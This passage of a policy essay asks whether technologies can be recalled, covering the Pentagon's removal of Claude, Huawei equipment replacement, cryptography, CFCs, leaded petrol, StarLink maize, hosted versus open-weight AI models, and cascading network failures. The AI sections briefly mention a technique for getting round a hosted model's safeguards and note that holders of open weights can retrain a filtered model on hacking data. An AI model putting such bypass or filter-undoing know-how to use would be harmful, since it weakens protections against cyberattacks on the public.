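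Accounts differ about Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Michael said that all work on Maven had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources contradicted the official account. Two people familiar with Maven had earlier told Reuters that it used many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, and one expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of the software. Michael was in a position to know, but he had also led the failed negotiations and had reason to present the removal as quick and easy. "Moved" could also mean that Palantir had installed another model while people were still rebuilding the workflows around it. His figure of 90% is also ambiguous, since he did not explain what he was counting.

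Even so, if the official figures are roughly right, the department removed a tool its staff valued from most of its classified systems in six and a half months, and from the rest a few weeks later. This was far quicker than Saunders's estimate suggested. The department could do this because it owned the systems and could order all their users to switch, as in the version of Arthur's example where all 1,000 users switch together. It also had substitutes that some users liked. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, although one contractor had told Reuters that Grok's answers were inconsistent.

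The case is much weaker evidence that anyone could remove AI altogether. The department replaced one company's model with similar models from other companies and kept encouraging its staff to use them. Claude remained on sale to everyone else, and one official told Vincent about paying for it at home. Michael thought the department's real mistake had been to rely on a single model, whoever made it. Keeping several in use, as Collingridge would have advised, would make it easier for the department to drop the next supplier but harder to give up AI as a whole.

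### Huawei equipment in rural networks

American telephone companies have had trouble removing equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Small rural carriers had installed it because it was cheap. Congress decided that it threatened national security, and under a law in force since 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) pays carriers to remove, replace and destroy it.

For years the FCC had too little money to reimburse carriers in full. Its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) gives the approved cost as $4.98 billion, but Congress at first provided only $1.9 billion. Carriers could therefore claim only about 39.5% of their costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the remaining $3.08 billion, which it has since repaid from an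 auction of radio frequencies. Carriers with no more than two million customers received full funding in spring 2025 and had until 8 May 2026 to finish.

Most of them missed the deadline. By mid-June they had completed 53 of 126 projects, or 42%, up from 13 in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). This large increase suggests that money had been the main obstacle. By the end of May, however, the FCC had approved claims for only about $1.5 billion, less than a third of the expected cost. Level 3, a larger company, has until May 2027 but has funding for only about 30% of its approved costs.

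The remaining delays are mostly physical. In their latest updates, about 35% of carriers reported trouble getting new equipment, twice the share of six months earlier. Others lacked workers or permits, or had lost time to bad weather. By September most unfinished carriers had until 8 November, and the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026) gives the reasons that four of them offered for needing more time:

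| Carrier | Cause of delay | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Country Wireless | Owner of the last five towers admits only crews it has certified, and the booked crew withdrew | 8 November 2026 |
| Copper Valley Wireless | Old equipment is gone, but three organisations must configure the new gateways together | 8 December 2026 |
| Velocity Communications | Mobile cell towers on wheels are scarce | 2 February 2027 |
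| NfinityLink | New core equipment lacked necessary protocols, power supplies arrived defective, and a ransomware attack cost six weeks | 8 March 2027 |

NfinityLink's new supplier may need up to 12 months to deliver because companies building data centres are buying the same equipment. Copper Valley has already removed and disposed of all its Huawei or ZTE equipment, but the FCC will not count its project as complete until the replacement equipment works. The share of equipment removed may therefore be well above 42%, which makes that figure hard to compare with the Pentagon's 90%.

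The FCC also has to check that the old equipment is gone. A provider in Utah could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its equipment and agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. In May the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty for another company that had refused inspectors access to two sites.

The FCC could have moved faster by refusing extensions, but this would have harmed people in the countryside. Carriers warned in February that permit delays and labour shortages could leave rural communities without connections, as Lee (2026) reported in *Telecommunications Providers Struggle to Meet May Rip-and-Replace Deadline*. This is the kind of harm that premise 2 predicts. The FCC instead let each carrier keep equipment the agency considers dangerous until the carrier had a replacement, which limited the harm of removal but left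 the original risk in place for years.

### Cryptography that everyone shares

Public-key cryptography is harder still to replace, because almost everyone with a computer uses it and nobody owns it. It lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and lets a phone check that an update comes from the phone's maker. Most of it uses algorithms that a large enough quantum computer could break. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first three "post-quantum" replacements in August 2024, and proposed later that year to disallow the old algorithms after 2035. White House officials estimated that the change would cost federal agencies $7.1 billion over about ten years, excluding national security systems.

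Other agencies have set similarly long timetables. In 2022 the US National Security Agency published a staged schedule, running to 2035, for national security systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to find out where they use the old algorithms by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. The first step alone may take years, because many organisations have no list of the cryptography inside the products they buy.

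Moving early is also risky, as Collingridge's dilemma suggests. In 2022 NIST was still considering a post-quantum algorithm called SIKE when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it. Their paper, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2022), describes recovering a secret key in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Anyone who had already adopted SIKE would have had to migrate again.

As in Arthur's model, the value of each algorithm depends on how many others use it. A website that accepts only the new algorithms turns away every visitor with old software, so its owner normally keeps supporting the old ones too. While the old algorithms remain available, an attacker may be able to trick two up-to-date computers into using them, so a website halfway through its migration may have much less than half the protection of one that has finished.

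The switch to post-quantum cryptography has been quickest where a few companies could make it for all their users. Cloudflare, which relays a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled already used post-quantum key agreement. Browser makers had turned it on in routine updates, and most of their users never noticed. Digital signatures are further behind. So are devices such as satellites and electricity meters, because their owners may have to replace the hardware to change the algorithm.

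The history of SHA-1, an algorithm used in digital signatures, shows how long it can take for the last users to give up a technology. Researchers led by Xiaoyun Wang found in 2005 that SHA-1 was weaker than its designers had intended. A stronger, free replacement, SHA-2, had been available since 2001, but the main browsers accepted SHA-1 certificates from websites until about 2017, and NIST has given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using the algorithm. Even with a substitute available, no one could move all the users together, and the removal will have taken about 25 years.

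Replacing an encryption algorithm also does not protect messages that somebody has already intercepted. An intelligence agency can store them and read them once it learns how to break the old algorithm, even if everyone has stopped using it by then.

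## Which technologies have been called back after spreading

Governments and companies have withdrawn several technologies after they spread, so Suleyman's claim that technology "has never been contained" is false if taken literally. Premise 3 makes the narrower claim that nobody can call back a technology that others have copied, just as nobody can take back a message that an intelligence agency has already stored. The withdrawals shared many conditions, most of which are absent for technologies that anyone can copy.

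### How far people can revoke a technology

A recall has to reach everything that keeps a technology in use, which may be one building or millions of private computers. Roughly in order, from the easiest to revoke to the hardest:

1. **A service run from one place.** Users send requests to the provider's computers and never hold the technology themselves, so the provider can cut everyone off at once.
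2. **A product that wears out.** Owners keep what they have bought, but once the factories stop, the number in use falls by itself.
3. **Software already copied.** Copies do not wear out, and anyone who has one can make more for almost nothing.
4. **Published knowledge.** People who have learned how to build a device can still build it after every document is gone, and others may work it out independently.
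5. **Something that reproduces itself.** A seed or a virus multiplies without anyone deciding to copy it, so a recall that misses a few can fail completely.

Suppose a government closes the only factory that makes a certain refrigerator, and one in 15 of the remaining machines breaks down each year. After 45 years, fewer than 5% still run, and nobody has had to collect any. Now suppose the government destroys 99% of a weed that doubles in number every year. The weed returns to its old numbers in less than seven years.

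People may be able to prevent a technology's worst use even when they cannot revoke the technology itself. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) recounts that the case lapsed after somebody else published an independent article on the subject. Hydrogen bombs remain rare because a builder also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which states guard closely. Even something that reproduces itself can sometimes be eliminated. Smallpox spread for many centuries, but vaccinators had eradicated it by 1980.

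### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard chemicals for refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production in stages. The treaty now has 198 parties and controls nearly 100 substances. According to the UN Environment Programme, countries have phased out 99% of these substances, or about 1.8 million tonnes, weighted by the damage each does to ozone. Most of the remaining 1% consists of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers adopted as a less damaging substitute for CFCs.

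Phasing out CFCs didn't require collecting the world's refrigerators. A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Once they switched to substitutes, the old equipment gradually wore out. The 99% figure covers what countries make and use, but not what is left over. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, which stays in the air for about 50 years. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* cites projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level around 2040 across much of the world and in 2066 over Antarctica, 79 years after the treaty.

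The treaty has also survived large-scale cheating. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, so someone was apparently making it illegally. A year later, a team led by Matthew Rigby used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase, possibly more, to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. By 2019, global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

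The illegal producers operated for several years before anyone exposed them, but emissions fell soon afterwards. Scientists traced only part of the increase to its source, partly because large areas of the world are too far from any monitoring station. These gaps may grow, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. Watching the ozone hole is a poor substitute for measuring the gases because the weather also affects it. The hole worsened in 2026 because of the weather, although NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors it, considers the long-term recovery on track.

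### Leaded petrol

Refiners added lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly. Its dangers were apparent as early as 1924, when dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery in the United States went to hospital and five died after suffering convulsions. Even so, almost all petrol sold worldwide contained lead until the 1970s.

Rich countries began to remove lead from petrol partly for health reasons and partly because it ruins the catalytic converters that clean a car's exhaust. By 2002, when UNEP began a campaign to end the use of leaded petrol elsewhere, the United States, China and India had already stopped using it. North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan had stopped by 2016. Algeria was last, in July 2021, and UNEP then declared the "official end" of leaded petrol in cars, according to The Independent's *UN hails end of poisonous leaded gas use in cars worldwide* (2021).

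The withdrawal of leaded petrol took about half a century, even though there was hardly any old stock to recall because drivers burn a tank within weeks. Refineries needed new equipment, and governments in poorer countries had other priorities. By the end, one British-based company, Innospec, dominated the trade in the lead additive. A technology ought to be easier to control when it has a single supplier, but Innospec wanted to keep its customers. In 2010 it pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to go on selling the additive.

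Leaded fuel disappeared from cars, which had a substitute, but many small piston-engined aircraft still use it. Some of their engines need a higher octane rating than ordinary unleaded petrol provides, and for decades no unleaded fuel suited the whole fleet.

### StarLink maize

StarLink was maize genetically engineered to produce Cry9C, a protein that kills insect pests. Aventis, a European company, sold it in the United States. Cry9C breaks down slowly in conditions like those of the human stomach, as some allergens do, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not rule out that people would be allergic to it. In 1998 the agency approved StarLink for animal feed and industrial uses, but not for human food.

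In September 2000, tests found DNA from StarLink corn in taco shells, and food companies recalled nearly 300 products. EPA's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink Corn* (2008) puts that year's planting at 350,420 acres, or 0.43% of American corn, and never more than 1.5% in any state. Such a small crop could reach so much food because grain stores mix deliveries from many farms and wind carries pollen between fields.

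Aventis stopped selling the seed within days and gave up its licence in October. It also agreed with the government to find the remaining grain and send it to permitted uses. A cheap test strip could detect one StarLink kernel among 800, so mills could check each delivery. If one kernel in 526 is StarLink, testing three batches of 800 kernels will miss it only about 1% of the time. Mills and other grain handlers ran more than four million tests on over four billion bushels. EPA (2007) reported that more than 99.99% of the 412 million bushels they tested in 2006 contained no detectable StarLink, and the next year the agency recommended an end to testing.

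The EPA's estimate of high-end exposure fell from 57 micrograms of Cry9C per person per day in 2000 to 0.007 in 2006. Some of this 8,000-fold drop came from better data, since the agency's scientific advisers had called the first estimate "considerably high". Still, the test results leave little doubt that StarLink had nearly disappeared. A University of Hawaii bulletin mentions reports of traces, including in food aid in 2002 and 2005 and in a 2013 study.

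The withdrawal was expensive. Aventis and its partners agreed in 2003 to pay $110 million to farmers, many of whom had never planted StarLink. The economists Colin Carter and Aaron Smith later estimated that the contamination had lowered the price of American maize by about 7% for at least a year. The withdrawal may have prevented little harm, since none of the people who reported allergic symptoms and agreed to a blood test had antibodies to the protein.

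Living plants can be among the hardest technologies to recall because they reproduce, but cultivated maize does so poorly without human help and rarely survives outside fields. Most American farmers also buy new seed every year, so once seed companies had removed StarLink maize from their stocks, farmers only had to deal with stray plants from spilled grain. A weed with the same gene would have been much harder to recall.

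### Strong encryption

For most of the twentieth century, encryption was a military technology, and the US government classed it with munitions. A company that wanted to export it needed a licence for each customer. When academics began publishing research on encryption in the late 1970s, the government tried to control the publications and failed. It had more success controlling exports. American computer companies made over half their sales abroad and did not want to build two versions of every product, so they often sold the same weak encryption at home that they exported.

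Diffie and Landau judge that this policy worked for 40 of its 50 years. Both opposed the controls, and Diffie helped invent public-key cryptography, so they had no reason to exaggerate the government's success.

Export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s for several reasons. Businesses needed encryption to trade safely over the internet. A 1992 agreement made it easier for companies to export products with 40-bit keys, but a personal computer could break such a key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, so a 56-bit key is 65,536 times harder to break than a 40-bit one. Longer keys placed almost no extra burden on users, so customers saw no reason to accept short ones. When the government allowed 56-bit keys in 1998, customers already wanted 128-bit keys.

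Customers could also buy encryption elsewhere. Schneier (1999) says in *International Cryptography* that several studies had found hundreds of encryption products designed, built and marketed outside the United States. Each year the controls became less effective at keeping encryption from foreigners, and American companies lost more business because of them.

Meanwhile, more encryption software was coming from outside the companies that the government could regulate. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote a free email program called PGP with keys far longer than the export rules permitted. A grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government did not try to stop it. Other free programs came from loose groups of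 volunteers in many countries, so if an American left the encryption out, a foreigner could add it.

The courts never settled whether the government could restrict published code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, argued that his code was protected speech and won twice, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case and never reheard it. In January 2000 the government stopped using key length as its main test for restricting encryption exports and allowed most widely sold products to be exported after a single review.

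### What the successful withdrawals had in common

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol | StarLink | Strong encryption by the late 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A small group of chemical companies | Few makers of the additive | One company controlled it | Anyone who could program |
| Substitute | For most uses | For cars, but not all aircraft | Ordinary maize | Only weaker encryption |
| Detectable violations | Yes, by sampling the air | Yes, by testing fuel | Yes, by testing grain | Rarely, since people copy files in private |
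| Natural turnover | Years to decades | Weeks | A few harvests | None |
| Physical inputs | Chemical plants | Additive plants and refineries | Seed and land | An ordinary computer |

Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since the three successes had nearly all of them and encryption had none. Comparisons within the cases are more helpful. Leaded fuel survived in aircraft but not in cars, which suggests that having a substitute matters a great deal. The mathematics of encryption was public throughout, but the controls worked while a few companies supplied most products and collapsed when volunteers could write and distribute their own.

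Fast turnover of stock seems to matter less than one might expect, because it clears old stock only after somebody has stopped the supply. Leaded petrol had the fastest turnover, but still took decades to remove.

The three successes refute the claim that nobody has ever contained a technology, but they are weaker evidence against premise 3, which concerns copying. Governments could control CFCs and lead at the factory, and Aventis could withdraw StarLink's seed. None of them had to retrieve a file from everyone who had downloaded it. People also didn't have to give up refrigerators, cars or maize, just as the Pentagon did not give up AI when it removed Claude. Suleyman could reasonably reply that these were recalls of particular versions and that the broader technologies are as widespread as ever.

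### AI that its maker can switch off

An AI model can rank near the top or much lower, depending on how its developer releases it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that American laboratories generally keep the weights of their best models (the billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training) on private servers.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two such models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). By the following evening, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the models were off.

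The shutdown was also easy to reverse. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026), and customers began to regain access the next day. No one had to rebuild or redistribute the models. A government that is unsure whether a hosted model is dangerous can therefore suspend access while it investigates, although customers have to do without the model in the meantime.

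Anthropic doubted that suspending Fable 5 would achieve much. It understood that the government was worried about a way to get round the model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had seen the technique reveal only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying this, but it is true that switching off one model removes a capability only if users cannot get it from another. Users also keep any code the model has already written, and a suspension would not stop somebody who had stolen the weights.

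### AI that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer switch the model off. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and made it available through its own apps. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Until the weights were published, Moonshot could withdraw the model as easily as Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5. Afterwards it could take down its own download page but not delete other people's copies.

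Moonshot knew this and removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before the release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
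| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Suleyman argues that decisions "at the source can still shape outcomes", and these figures support his claim a little. The filter doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. An attacker who wanted a more capable model could download DeepSeek's instead, and people who hold the filtered model's weights can train it further on their own hacking examples. Removing dangerous material makes misuse harder and more expensive, which may deter amateurs, but a well-funded group can undo some of the filter's effect.

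If the US government tried to prevent the publication of model weights, it would face the question that the courts left open in Bernstein's case. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech and wants any licensing system to include protections for speech regardless. A US ban would also not directly bind a company in Beijing.

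People who are less worried about open weights reply that copies are useless without hardware. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with the necessary computing power can use an open model however they like. Getting that computing power is a real obstacle for the largest models. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi K3, on which the new model is built, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. A user therefore needs at least ten AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice probably two servers with eight chips each.

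Few people own such machines, but many can rent them. At $4 an hour for each chip, 16 would cost about $1,500 a day, which a criminal gang could easily afford. Smaller open models run on a good home computer. The need for hardware limits how many copies of a large model can run at once and gives governments something physical to control, such as the chip supply, but it does much less to stop a determined group from running one copy.

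A second reply is that old copies matter less as models improve. By Moonshot's figures, K3 solved fewer than half as many tasks as K3.1 Pro, so an attacker who can download K3.1 Pro has little reason to use K3. People eventually abandon old models without a recall, as they do old refrigerators. How fast this happens is harder to measure. When NIST compared American and Chinese models, it had to estimate K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so it gave that estimate a wider margin of error than the others.

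But K3 lost importance because a more capable open model replaced it, and nobody can recall that one either. Attackers have gained from the change. The reply works only if defenders improve faster than attackers, for example by using stronger hosted models to find and fix flaws first. Even then, K3 can still attack any computer whose owner has not installed the fixes, and the long life of worms such as Conficker suggests that there will be many such computers.

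An old model is still useful for any task it already does well enough, even after better models appear. If an open model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, its copies would remain dangerous no matter how many better models followed. But the amateur would still need laboratory equipment and biological materials, which governments can restrict even when they cannot recall the model.

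## How a local failure spreads, and whether more links make it worse

A technology that nobody can recall may still be tolerable if its failures stay local, which premise 4 denies. When a failure does spread, it usually does so through a cascade, in which each failure helps cause the next. Cascades have blacked out whole countries, but grid companies lose power lines and banks lose money on bad loans all the time, usually with no wider effect. To defend the premise, the pessimist has to explain why some faults spread when most do not.

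### How one failure causes another

When a part fails, its work often shifts to its neighbours, which fail in turn if they cannot carry the extra load. Suppose five power lines run side by side between two cities. Each carries 80 megawatts and shuts down above 95. If one line fails, the other four have to carry 100 megawatts each, so they all shut down. If each line had been carrying 70 megawatts, the remaining four would have carried 87.5 each and stayed on.

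This kind of overload helped break up the western North American power grid on 10 August 1996. A heavily loaded line in Oregon sagged into a tree and shut down, and its power moved to weaker lines nearby. Within minutes the grid had split into four pieces, and about 7.5 million customers lost power.

Adding power lines to a grid makes a single failure easier to survive. Two equal lines can survive the loss of one only if each normally runs at no more than half its limit. With five lines the safe level is 80%, and with 20 it is 95%. But a grid company may respond to the extra safety by running its lines harder. If it runs all 20 at 95%, it can lose any one safely, but if two fail together, the other 18 overload.

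A part can also fail because something it depends on has failed, as when the card processor in the invented case stopped 2,000 shops from taking cards. If two systems depend on each other, a failure can pass back and forth between them. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, illustrate this with a map of Italy, which had a nationwide blackout in September 2003. In their model, each communication server draws electricity from the nearest power station, and the stations need the servers for control. When one station fails, four servers lose power, and three more lose contact with the main communication network. The stations that relied on those seven servers then shut down, which cuts off further stations, until more than half the system is out. The locations are real but the cascade is simulated, so it shows how such a failure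 could spread without establishing how the 2003 blackout happened.

Other parts can withstand a few failures around them but not many. A bank might survive if one of its ten borrowers defaults but collapse if three do. The first two defaults may do the bank no lasting harm on their own, but they leave it unable to survive the third. This threshold makes failure spread differently from a disease, in which each infected contact adds a separate risk.

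### Two networks that need each other

The review by Havlin and his co-authors builds on a model that Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) published under the same title. The model has two networks, for example of power stations and servers, with links placed at random inside each. Each station is paired with one server, and the two depend on each other. Some stations, chosen at random, then fail. A station or server keeps working only if it still belongs to the largest connected group in its own network and its partner is also working.

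If ⟨k⟩ is again the mean number of links per node, the share of nodes that must survive the initial damage is:

one network alone: 1 / ⟨k⟩

two mutually dependent networks: 2.4554 / ⟨k⟩

A single network with an average of 4 links per node holds together until it has lost 75% of its nodes, but a pair of such networks that depend on each other collapses after losing about 39%.

The pair also collapses much more suddenly than a single network. If a single network with 4 links per node loses 39% of its nodes, about 54% of the original nodes still work together, and this share shrinks smoothly to zero as the loss approaches 75%. In the dependent pair, about 31% of the nodes still work just before the threshold, and practically none do just after it.

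Such a collapse can slow enough to look as if it is ending, then speed up again. Suppose 40% of the nodes fail, slightly more than the pair of networks can withstand. In the model, the share still working falls to 53% when the first network breaks up, to 43% when the second follows, and then to 39%, 36% and 34%. The drops keep shrinking, to about 1.4 percentage points in the eighth round, but then they grow again, and by the fifteenth round nothing is left.

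Links inside each network protect the pair. With 8 links per node instead of 4, the two networks can lose 69% of their nodes before they collapse, whereas with fewer than about 2.5 they fall apart even when undamaged. Dependencies between the networks make the pair easier to break, and they also remove the advantage that hubs normally provide. A single network with large hubs is very hard to break by random damage, because most failures hit nodes with few links. In a dependent pair, a hub with hundreds of links may depend on a node in the other network that has only one or two. Buldyrev and his co-authors therefore found that, for the same mean number of links, pairs with bigger hubs were easier to destroy.

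Few real systems depend on each other so completely. Some servers, for example, have emergency power supplies. Havlin and colleagues review later work in which only some nodes need a partner. The table combines two of their simulations, in which nodes have 2.5 links on average, with the results of the formulas above for the same number of links:

| Nodes that need the other network | Approximate loss that causes collapse | Type of collapse |
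|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | Gradual |
| 20% in one network, 75% in the other | 40% | Gradual |
| 70% in one network, 60% in the other | 25% | Abrupt |
| All | 2% | Abrupt |

Networks that depend less on each other can take more damage before they collapse, and if the dependence is low enough, the collapse is also gradual. Slowing the collapse may matter more in practice than tolerating more damage, because it gives people time to notice and respond.

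These figures may apply only loosely to real grids. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) subjected power networks to random failures and deliberate attacks. They used two measures of damage based only on the pattern of links, and a third based on a simulation of the resulting blackout. The measures showed some similar trends but were only mildly correlated in individual simulations. The researchers concluded that judging a grid's vulnerability by its pattern of links alone can be misleading.

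One reason is that electricity divides among all the available paths rather than following the shortest route, so the loss of one line may overload another far away. The model also assumes that any group of nodes cut off from the largest one stops working, whereas a small piece of a real grid can run by itself if it has its own power station. The model is good evidence that mutual dependency can turn a gradual decline into a sudden one, but poor evidence for any particular figure, such as 39%, in an actual country.

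### Why a well-connected network can look safe

The sociologist Duncan Watts applied a threshold model both to failing infrastructure and to people deciding whether to adopt a new technology. In Watts (2002), *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, each node fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed. If the fraction is 0.18, a node with five links fails as soon as one neighbour does, because one fifth is more than 0.18. A node with six links survives one failure but not two.

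A small initial failure can therefore start a large cascade only if enough nodes have five links or fewer and those nodes are linked to one another. Watts's condition is equivalent to R being greater than 1, where R counts only the neighbours that a single failure can bring down. With an average of half a link per node, R is 0.5, because the network consists of small fragments and a failure soon runs out of nodes to reach. With an average of 4 links, R is about 1.7 and large cascades are possible. With an average of 10, R is only about 0.1, because just 7% of nodes have few enough links for one failure to bring them down.

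Large cascades are thus possible only within a range of connectivity, about 1 to 6 links per node at this threshold. In this model, adding links makes a very sparse network more dangerous but a dense one safer.

Just inside the upper end of the window, most nodes can survive the loss of a neighbour, so nearly every failure stops at once. But a thin chain of weaker nodes still runs through the network, and a failure that touches it brings down enough of them to overwhelm the stronger ones. With an average of 6.14 links, only one of Watts's 1,000 trials produced a large cascade. It began like the others but spread through the entire network. An engineer who had seen only the other 999 trials would have had good reason to think the network safe.

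Protecting hubs works well against infections but is less useful against cascading failures. Watts found that in sparse networks, the best-connected nodes were far more likely than others to start a large cascade. In networks with almost too many links for large cascades to occur, this difference mostly disappeared, and ordinary nodes were more often the trigger because there were so many of them.

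Watts admitted that he lacked the data to tell which real systems resemble which part of his model. His result also depends on the rule that a node fails when a certain *fraction* of its neighbours have failed, so each extra link makes the others matter less. The rule is reasonable for a firm choosing software based on what its competitors use, and perhaps for a bank with many small borrowers, but it is wrong for a machine that needs all its parts.

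### Banks that share their losses

Banks lend to each other, so a bank that cannot pay its debts may cause its creditors to default on theirs. Economists have long disagreed about whether more lending between banks limits or worsens the spread of defaults. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows that the effect depends on the size of the loss.

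Suppose ten banks owe each other large sums, and each has $1 billion to spare after paying its depositors and other outside creditors, who come first. In a ring, each bank owes money only to the next. If one bank loses $4 billion, it uses up its spare billion and falls $3 billion short. The next bank absorbs $1 billion of this and falls $2 billion short, and the one after that falls $1 billion short. The fourth bank has just enough to pay its debts, so three banks fail.

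Now suppose each bank owes equal amounts to all nine others. The same $3 billion shortfall costs each creditor about $0.33 billion, which it can afford, so only the original bank fails. But if the original bank loses $12 billion, the shortfall is $11 billion, or about $1.22 billion for each creditor. None can afford that, so all ten banks fail. The critical loss is the total spare money in the system, here $10 billion.

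A third possibility is to divide the banks into two groups of five, with each bank owing equal amounts to the others in its group and nothing to the rest. The number of banks that fail is then:

| | Loss of $4 billion | Loss of $7 billion | Loss of $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| All ten linked to each other | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five | 1 | 5 | 5 |

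Linking all ten banks is the best arrangement for a loss of $7 billion and as bad as any for $12 billion. Splitting them into two groups limits the damage from the largest loss, but partly because the first bank's depositors and other outside creditors bear some of the loss. The split also works less well than the fully linked network for a medium-sized loss, since the five banks in the unaffected group absorb none of it.

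The paper assumes that all banks are the same size and, for its main results, that one bank suffers a single loss. Real banks vary widely in size, and they can also hurt one another without any direct loan, for example by selling the same assets in a panic. It still holds in general that sharing losses works while there is enough spare money to cover them, but beyond that point sharing exposes everyone to a loss that might have ruined only a few.

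This is compatible with Watts's result. His dense networks resist cascades that begin with a tiny number of failures, but he did not claim they would survive a large initial shock. In both models, adding links can replace frequent small failures with rare failures of the whole system, so people who judge such a system by its recent record will tend to overrate its safety.

### Disasters that pass through supply chains

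A link can help or harm, depending also on whether it provides an alternative or adds a requirement. A factory that can buy the same screws from ten suppliers is safer than one with a single screw supplier, but a factory that needs ten different parts, each from a single supplier, is less safe than either. If each supplier has a 1% chance of shutting down in a given year, independently of the others, the factory that needs ten parts has almost a 10% chance of losing at least one of them that year.

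Economists have measured how failures spread between firms by studying natural disasters, which hit some suppliers and not others regardless of how well they are run. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, used about three decades of records on American listed companies to compare those whose suppliers were in the path of a major disaster with those whose suppliers were not. When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by two to three percentage points. For each dollar of sales the supplier lost, its customers lost about $2.40.

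The losses were much larger when the supplier made something specialised, such as a patented component, that its customers could not easily buy elsewhere. They also spread to suppliers that no disaster had hit, because a manufacturer that lacks one part makes fewer products and so buys less of everything else.

These figures may overstate the effect in an average business relationship. American companies generally have to name only customers that account for more than a tenth of their sales, so the study mostly covers close and important links. Losing one of a hundred stationery suppliers would have little effect on a shop.

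Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, studied the earthquake and tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan in March 2011. They had a fuller record of who bought from whom, taken from a credit-reporting agency. Among firms outside the disaster area, sales growth fell by roughly three to four percentage points, compared with similar firms, for those with a supplier inside it, and by about three points for those with a customer inside it. The effect also reached the customers' customers and the suppliers' suppliers, though more weakly. Using a model of the whole economy, the paper estimates that the disaster lowered Japan's growth in the following year by 0.47 percentage points, even though the worst-hit prefectures produced only about 5% of the country's output.

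Both studies support premise 4 in a limited form. Failures travel along supply chains, and the total downstream loss sometimes exceeds the initial loss. But the harm to each firm was modest, and in Japan it faded with distance. In Buldyrev's model a node either works or does not, whereas a factory short of one component can use up its stock, redesign a product or pay more to a rival supplier. Most factories have the days or weeks these adjustments take, while operators of a power grid may have only seconds to respond.

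### Whether serious accidents are inevitable

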